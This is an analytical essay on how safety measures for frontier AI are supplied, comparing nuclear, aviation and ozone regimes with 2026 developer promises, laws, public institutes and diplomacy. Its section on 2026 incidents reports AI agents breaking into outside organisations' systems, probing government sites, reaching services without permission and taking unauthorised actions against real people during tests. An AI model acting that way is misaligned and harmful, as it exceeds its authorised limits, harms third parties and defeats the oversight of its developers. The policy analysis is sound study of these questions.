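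On reactor safety, the IAEA mostly gives advice. It publishes voluntary standards, and its experts review a plant or regulator only at the government's invitation. It can't close a dangerous reactor. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, countries report on their own reactors and question one another about the reports at regular meetings. For the April 2026 meeting, the United States submitted the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a section by INPO. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding duty to upgrade older reactors. The United States and others opposed it, and the parties settled in 2015 for a declaration with no legal force.

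The difference arises partly because the most influential members, the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, gain a private benefit from weapons inspections but would bear much of the burden of binding safety rules. Inspections mainly constrain states without nuclear weapons. The five accept them only at facilities they choose to offer, yet they benefit when other states don't acquire nuclear weapons. Safety rules would apply to their own power companies, and the five states run more than half of the world's reactors.

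Weapons inspections and reactor safety also differ in how member states see the danger. No state can deal with the threat of a neighbour's bomb through domestic measures. Most governments think they can look after their own reactors, and they expect an accident to do most of its harm in the country where it happens. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive material across Europe, but it led to duties to notify and assist other states, not to international control. Exporters also give states a reason to accept weapons inspections, because they supply nuclear fuel and equipment only on that condition. States don't lose these supplies for ignoring safety advice.

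This comparison is more informative than most because both cases involve the same members and the same board. It suggests that an AI agency with many members could be strict about secret projects in other countries and lenient towards its leading members' companies. Exempting the strongest states would also do more damage in AI, because the states with the most advanced developers create most of the hazard.

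### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | Private benefits | Safety measures supplied | What made parties comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 14 executives from the member utilities | Fewer shutdowns, cheaper insurance | Inspections and shared warnings, mostly confidential | Peer pressure, insurance, the NRC |
| 737 MAX | FAA, with Boeing's employees doing many of the checks | Faster sales, less pilot training | Certification that missed a fatal flaw | Legal rules, with weak checks on the applicant |
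| Montreal Protocol | Nearly all states | Markets for substitutes, aid, access to trade | Elimination of almost all the banned substances | Trade limits, funding, atmospheric measurements |
| IAEA weapons inspections | 35-member board | Access to nuclear technology; nuclear powers keep their lead | Inspections and reports of breaches | Export conditions, the Security Council |
| IAEA reactor safety | The same board, and each state for its own reactors | Technical help | Standards, advice and peer review | Mainly reputation |

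The penalty for refusing to cooperate fits the results in these cases better than the number of decision-makers does. A utility that left INPO risked its insurance, a country outside the ozone treaty lost trade, and a state that refused weapons inspections lost access to nuclear supplies, but a state that declines advice on reactor safety loses almost nothing. The number of decision-makers explains little, because a narrow group and an almost universal treaty both did well, while the IAEA was strong on weapons inspections and weak on reactor safety.

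### How far the cases can be trusted

Four organisations are too few to separate one cause from another. INPO, for example, was founded after a famous accident, and its members shared a hazard and an insurer and faced a strict regulator. Nobody can tell from its history alone which of these conditions mattered.

INPO and the ozone treaty are also familiar because they worked, and the 737 MAX because it didn't. Less successful arrangements of the same kind are easy to overlook. In 2004, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

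A further difficulty is that disasters are rare, so a long period without one may be luck. The United States has had no reactor accident on the scale of Three Mile Island in 47 years. If such accidents happened once every 25 years on average, the chance of a gap that long would still be about 15%. The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence of improvement, because shutdowns used to happen often enough for a decline to be measured.

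Finally, these technologies changed slowly. The MAX descended from an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and reactors run for decades with the same basic design. Belfield, who models his proposed AI agency on the IAEA, notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the warning about CFCs, and developing countries had until 2010 to stop using them. INPO took only nine months to set up, but it still examines each plant only about every two years. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time, so the models examined at one inspection would be obsolete by the next.

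## What existing AI arrangements have delivered

Frontier AI has had its own governance arrangements since 2023. By early December 2026, developers had made promises to governments and to one another, the European Union and several US states had passed laws, and public institutes were testing models before release. These arrangements make people safer only when someone evaluates a model, audits a company, reports an accident, secures model weights, shares research or slows development. By that standard, they have delivered much less than announced.

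### Promises among developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This information is a club good that only members receive, so outsiders can't tell how much is shared. The Forum also publishes technical papers and helped set up a research fund of just over $10 million, about an eighth of what INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, spent in one year.

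At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish their risk thresholds by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. Later in 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies, or 60% of the signatories, but this figure measures only whether a policy exists.

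In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the disclosed conduct of 16 companies against an earlier set of promises, made to the White House from 2023. The average company earned just over half the available points, and OpenAI earned the most, 83%. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Because the scores cover only what companies disclosed, some may protect their weights better than their scores suggest, but rivals can't tell whose security is weakest.

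Anthropic had gone further than most by pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change matches the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* criticises a related provision that lets Anthropic weaken its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The paper favours conditional promises of this kind because rivals can see in advance how a company will respond, but notes that this one only relaxes a commitment.

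In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company uses internally before release, which most outside testing misses. If they may report only to the company, however, their work will be a private service to it. The public would gain most if evaluators could publish without the company's permission, or at least warn a regulator.

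### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. No Chinese developer is a party to it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign.

In the one-page text, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for unintended access to other systems, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems. The signatories also agree to meet regularly to develop common standards.

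Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, the same weakness that Ball's government commission was meant to correct among private certifiers. Even honest auditors would produce results that couldn't be compared if they used different methods. If one auditor passed a model after 50 hours of testing and another failed a similar model after 500, the different results might be due entirely to the testing.

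The signatories set no dates until December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. The first deadline is 93 days after the signing and does not require an audit.

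The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and quotes the president calling it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is separately investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might be charged with deception, so existing consumer law could give the Accord some legal force.

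Companies also have an informal reason to cooperate. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato, a libertarian think tank, objects that no agency is responsible for judging compliance and no threshold defines a breach. A threat like this can get companies to negotiate, but it rewards them for pleasing officials, which they might do by being safe or in some other way.

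### Duties in force and duties to come

Unlike these promises, legal duties are backed by penalties, but several of the best-known laws do not yet apply.

| Jurisdiction | In force in early December 2026 | Starts later |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluations, incident reports and security for the most capable models, with fines since August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses of AI, December 2027 and August 2028 |
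| California | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Systems for independent verifiers and registered auditors |
| New York | No safety duties yet | Frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries, January 2027 |
| Illinois | No audit duty yet | Annual independent audits, 2028 |
| US federal government | No frontier safety statute | Three proposals in Congress, none passed |

The EU imposes the broadest duties in force. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge from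 the number of fines whether they work.

California's law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they know most about their models, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. This should help legislators who must otherwise choose between acting too early on poor evidence and acting too late. The report also finds that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

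Disclosure still leaves companies free to choose a weak framework. California's fines are also small, at up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a company has revenue of $20 billion a year, and skipping a week of required safety work would gain it a tenth of a week's revenue, or about $38 million. A single California fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The maximum EU fine would be $600 million, which would deter the company if the chance of being fined exceeded about 6.4%. Bad publicity and fines for repeated violations would add to the deterrent in California.

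New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, if they are developed, deployed or operating in New York. Their developers, wherever headquartered, must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also register, publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York has opened its reporting portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

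Starting in 2028, Illinois will add the first annual independent audits. *United States*, Tam's guide for developers and their business partners, also describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

Audits under law may reach California sooner. Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. His November recommendations go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would let the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. This cap would be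 a direct legal limit on speed, but the legislature has not enacted it.

Gillian Hadfield, who helped write the proposal for regulatory markets, advised on the recommendations. Such experts are few, and any system of independent verifiers will have to compete with companies to hire them. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI.

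### Does anyone license frontier developers?

No law in the EU or the United States requires a developer to obtain a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but only after the developer has released it there. China comes closer to licensing for products offered to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes licensing, describes the Chinese government as holding a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. The government is giving permission to offer a service, partly for political reasons, rather than a licence to develop frontier AI safely.

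The US government has nevertheless controlled some releases without a licensing law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directs agencies to develop standards and evaluations for cybersecurity, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier and that the disagreement was over a perceived security flaw.

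OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company complied but said this should not become "the long-term default". The preview began on 26 June, and Axios reported government approval for a broad launch on 8 July. If the government caused the whole delay, it held back the broad launch by at least 12 days, while selected organisations could already use the model.

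The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. A White House official denied this and said that the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. The same story cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A government request puts pressure on a company that has just seen a rival lose access to its market.

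In August the administration agreed on a voluntary framework with the leading companies, but it did not publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the terms based on what sources told Nolan and other reporters. Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, preferably in nearly finished form. During the review the company's own staff may have only limited access to the model, which would slow internal use as well as sales. Models with freely available weights appear to be exempt, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) also reports that the framework does not restrict open models after release. Some of the strongest Chinese models are open, so the review would miss them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the text was still secret in mid-October. Conner also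 wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

This arrangement creates the private benefits that are a concern in the winning-coalition model. Officials can grant early access, and a government review may become a mark of approval that smaller and open-source developers can't get. Nolan reports that such developers fear this. Secrecy also weakens the argument for treating American voters as the selectorate, because voters can't punish a president for lax or biased reviews they know nothing about. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party, but not the other, receiving a new model before an election, though it offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

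Congress could replace this improvised system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would license releases. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with a Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment.

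### Public institutes and diplomacy

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. By the end of 2025, it had evaluated more than 30 models. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, test some models before release under voluntary agreements, and their findings have led to fixes. OpenAI said in 2025 that it fixed two security weaknesses in one of its products within a working day of hearing from CAISI.

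AISI supplies public goods too. Anyone can use its testing software, and in 2025 it launched an international fund for alignment research with £15 million. It also publishes results that a developer may not welcome. On 28 September 2026, The Next Web reported AISI's finding that a version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra 25 days earlier. AISI tested the model before release but had no power to make OpenAI delay the release until customers could consider this finding.

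In 2024, nine countries and the EU linked their AI safety institutes in an international network. Its members have run joint tests, some in several languages, which helps them agree on methods. This work is a cheap and useful best-shot good. China isn't a member, and the network has no authority over developers.

The United Nations has created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 over US opposition. The panel is to publish yearly assessments without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. The dialogue, first planned for Geneva in July 2026, lets every member state discuss AI but gives them no power to bind developers. Both bodies have the broad membership that is preferable under the winning-coalition model, but they have almost no budget to divide and can't order safety measures.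 Their record therefore can't be used to test the model's prediction for a broad body with real powers.

The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Such a channel could help each side recognise when an incident is accidental, but it does not limit the pace of AI development. The governments do not have to publish what they share through it, so outsiders may never know how well it works.

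### The 2026 incidents as a test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) broke into outside organisations' systems. The incidents show which safety measures were available when developers needed them.

| Incident | Who disclosed it, and when | Work paused or changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
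| Anthropic models at three organisations, from April | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at an unnamed company | Meta, early August | No pause reported |
| UK AISI's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, July | AISI, by 6 August | AISI began building new controls and monitoring |
| An OpenAI agent during training, 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | OpenAI paused other training and tool use of its most capable models |

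Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed the break-in three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI's researchers later traced the behaviour back to early May, according to a conference account that Nolan relays, so there were about two months in which better monitoring might have caught it.

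The Anthropic cases took longer to become public. The company disclosed them on 30 July, at least three months after the first one occurred, according to Anadolu Agency. Nolan writes that Irregular, the outside company involved in Meta's evaluation, described both companies' cases as the same type of error in setting up tests. If so, a prompt report from Anthropic might have helped Meta avoid the error.

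Public bodies also make mistakes. In AISI's own tests, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI attributed these actions to a few connected behaviours. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, and it disclosed the actions within about five weeks. Evaluations are a safety measure, but they can endanger third parties, and whoever pays for a test has an incentive to spend too little on protecting them because the harm falls on someone else.

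Probably no rule required all these disclosures. California's law was in force, but it treats loss of control as a critical incident only when it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody could fall outside both definitions. The EU's duty to report serious incidents was also in force. It mainly covers serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights, and the Commission could not fine anyone until 20 days after the Hugging Face attack ended. New York's 72-hour rule will set a shorter deadline, but a deadline helps only after somebody notices the incident. At OpenAI, and probably at Anthropic, much of the delay came before anyone noticed.

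No rule required the pauses either. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped, for two weeks, the training it uses to prepare models for deployment. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, its largest run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The summer pauses gave the companies time for repairs without keeping new models off the market for long. They lasted weeks, compared with the 12-month delay in the mildest common rule that Gan examines.

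OpenAI's response in September was stronger. After an agent reached an outside service without permission, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press tied the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. This is probably the clearest case of a developer giving up speed for safety. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and much of the benefit may therefore have been private.

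Public-goods theory predicts few voluntary incident reports, yet OpenAI published a detailed one on 26 August, together with independent reports by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI had much less to gain by staying silent. A company that expects an official investigation may also prefer to give its own account first. Admitting a failure is less embarrassing once another developer has done so, which may help explain why three companies came forward within a few weeks. None of these reasons would apply to an accident that no outsider noticed.

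These reports also came after each organisation had decided how to respond. *The coordination gap* argues that developers should file plans in a shared registry, describing what they would do in specified emergencies and what would trigger those actions. A public authority would check the plans for conflicts and omissions, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act as promised. Such a registry could have required each developer to say in advance whether it would stop similar evaluations if another developer reported a breach.

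### Which supplier provided which measure

| Safety measure | Developers | Laws | Public institutes and diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Own tests and invited testers | Required in the EU | UK and US tests before release; voluntary US review |
| Audits | Accord auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Illinois, from 2028 | No regular company audits |
| Incident reports | Detailed reports after the 2026 breaches | EU and California; New York from January 2027 | AISI's report on its own tests; US–China channel announced |
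| Secured weights | Private protection, with little public evidence | Required in the EU; described in Californian frameworks | Advice and some testing |
| Shared research | Papers and a fund of over $10 million | No general duty | AISI's grants and software; joint tests |
| Restraint on speed | Pauses of a few weeks; one shelved release | No limit on speed | At least 12 days for GPT-5.6; export controls on Anthropic |

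Evaluations are the best supplied of the six, and all three kinds of supplier provide them. They also suit companies commercially, because they reveal faults before customers do and rarely stop a release. Audits are the least advanced, although nearly every new proposal relies on them. Because an audit checks whether a company does what it said it would, the first results will matter more than more promises.

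Restraint is the only measure in the table that no one has supplied jointly. Each developer's pause covered only its own work, and the US government restricted one company at a time, so rivals were free to continue. Even the two most forceful government actions applied to the release of models and did not limit the research that produces them.

### Why the record can't settle the comparison

These arrangements overlapped. When OpenAI paused training in August, it faced embarrassed industry partners, California's reporting law, new EU powers and an administration that had recently restricted a competitor. It also had a security problem to fix. The pause can't be credited to any one arrangement, and it might have happened without any of them.

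Incidents lead to new rules, so rules and danger seem to appear together. The Accord followed the summer's breaches by about two months. A simple count of incidents before and after the Accord would combine its effect with those of more capable models, greater alertness and any repairs companies had already made. Companies that volunteer for an arrangement may already have been more careful than others.

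A good reporting law can make the safety record look worse. Suppose developers have ten incidents a year and disclose three. If a law reduces incidents to five but leads developers to disclose four, the public count rises even though safety has improved. Without an estimate of undisclosed incidents, nobody can distinguish this law from one that failed.

Different starting dates are less useful to researchers here than they would normally be, because the same few companies offer the same models everywhere. If New York's law made a model safer in 2027, that model would also be safer in a state with no such law, so comparing the two states could miss the law's effect. Researchers could instead compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, although there may be only one or two on each side.

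The largest gap in the evidence is that several arrangements have never existed. No international body can inspect or stop a frontier developer, no group of states runs a joint frontier project, and no two rival states have agreed to pause. The evidence comes almost entirely from voluntary promises, new laws and one government acting case by case, during a period without a catastrophe. It can show that those arrangements supplied little restraint. A broad body with the power to require restraint might have done better, or it might still have been negotiating its rules when the agents reached Hugging Face.
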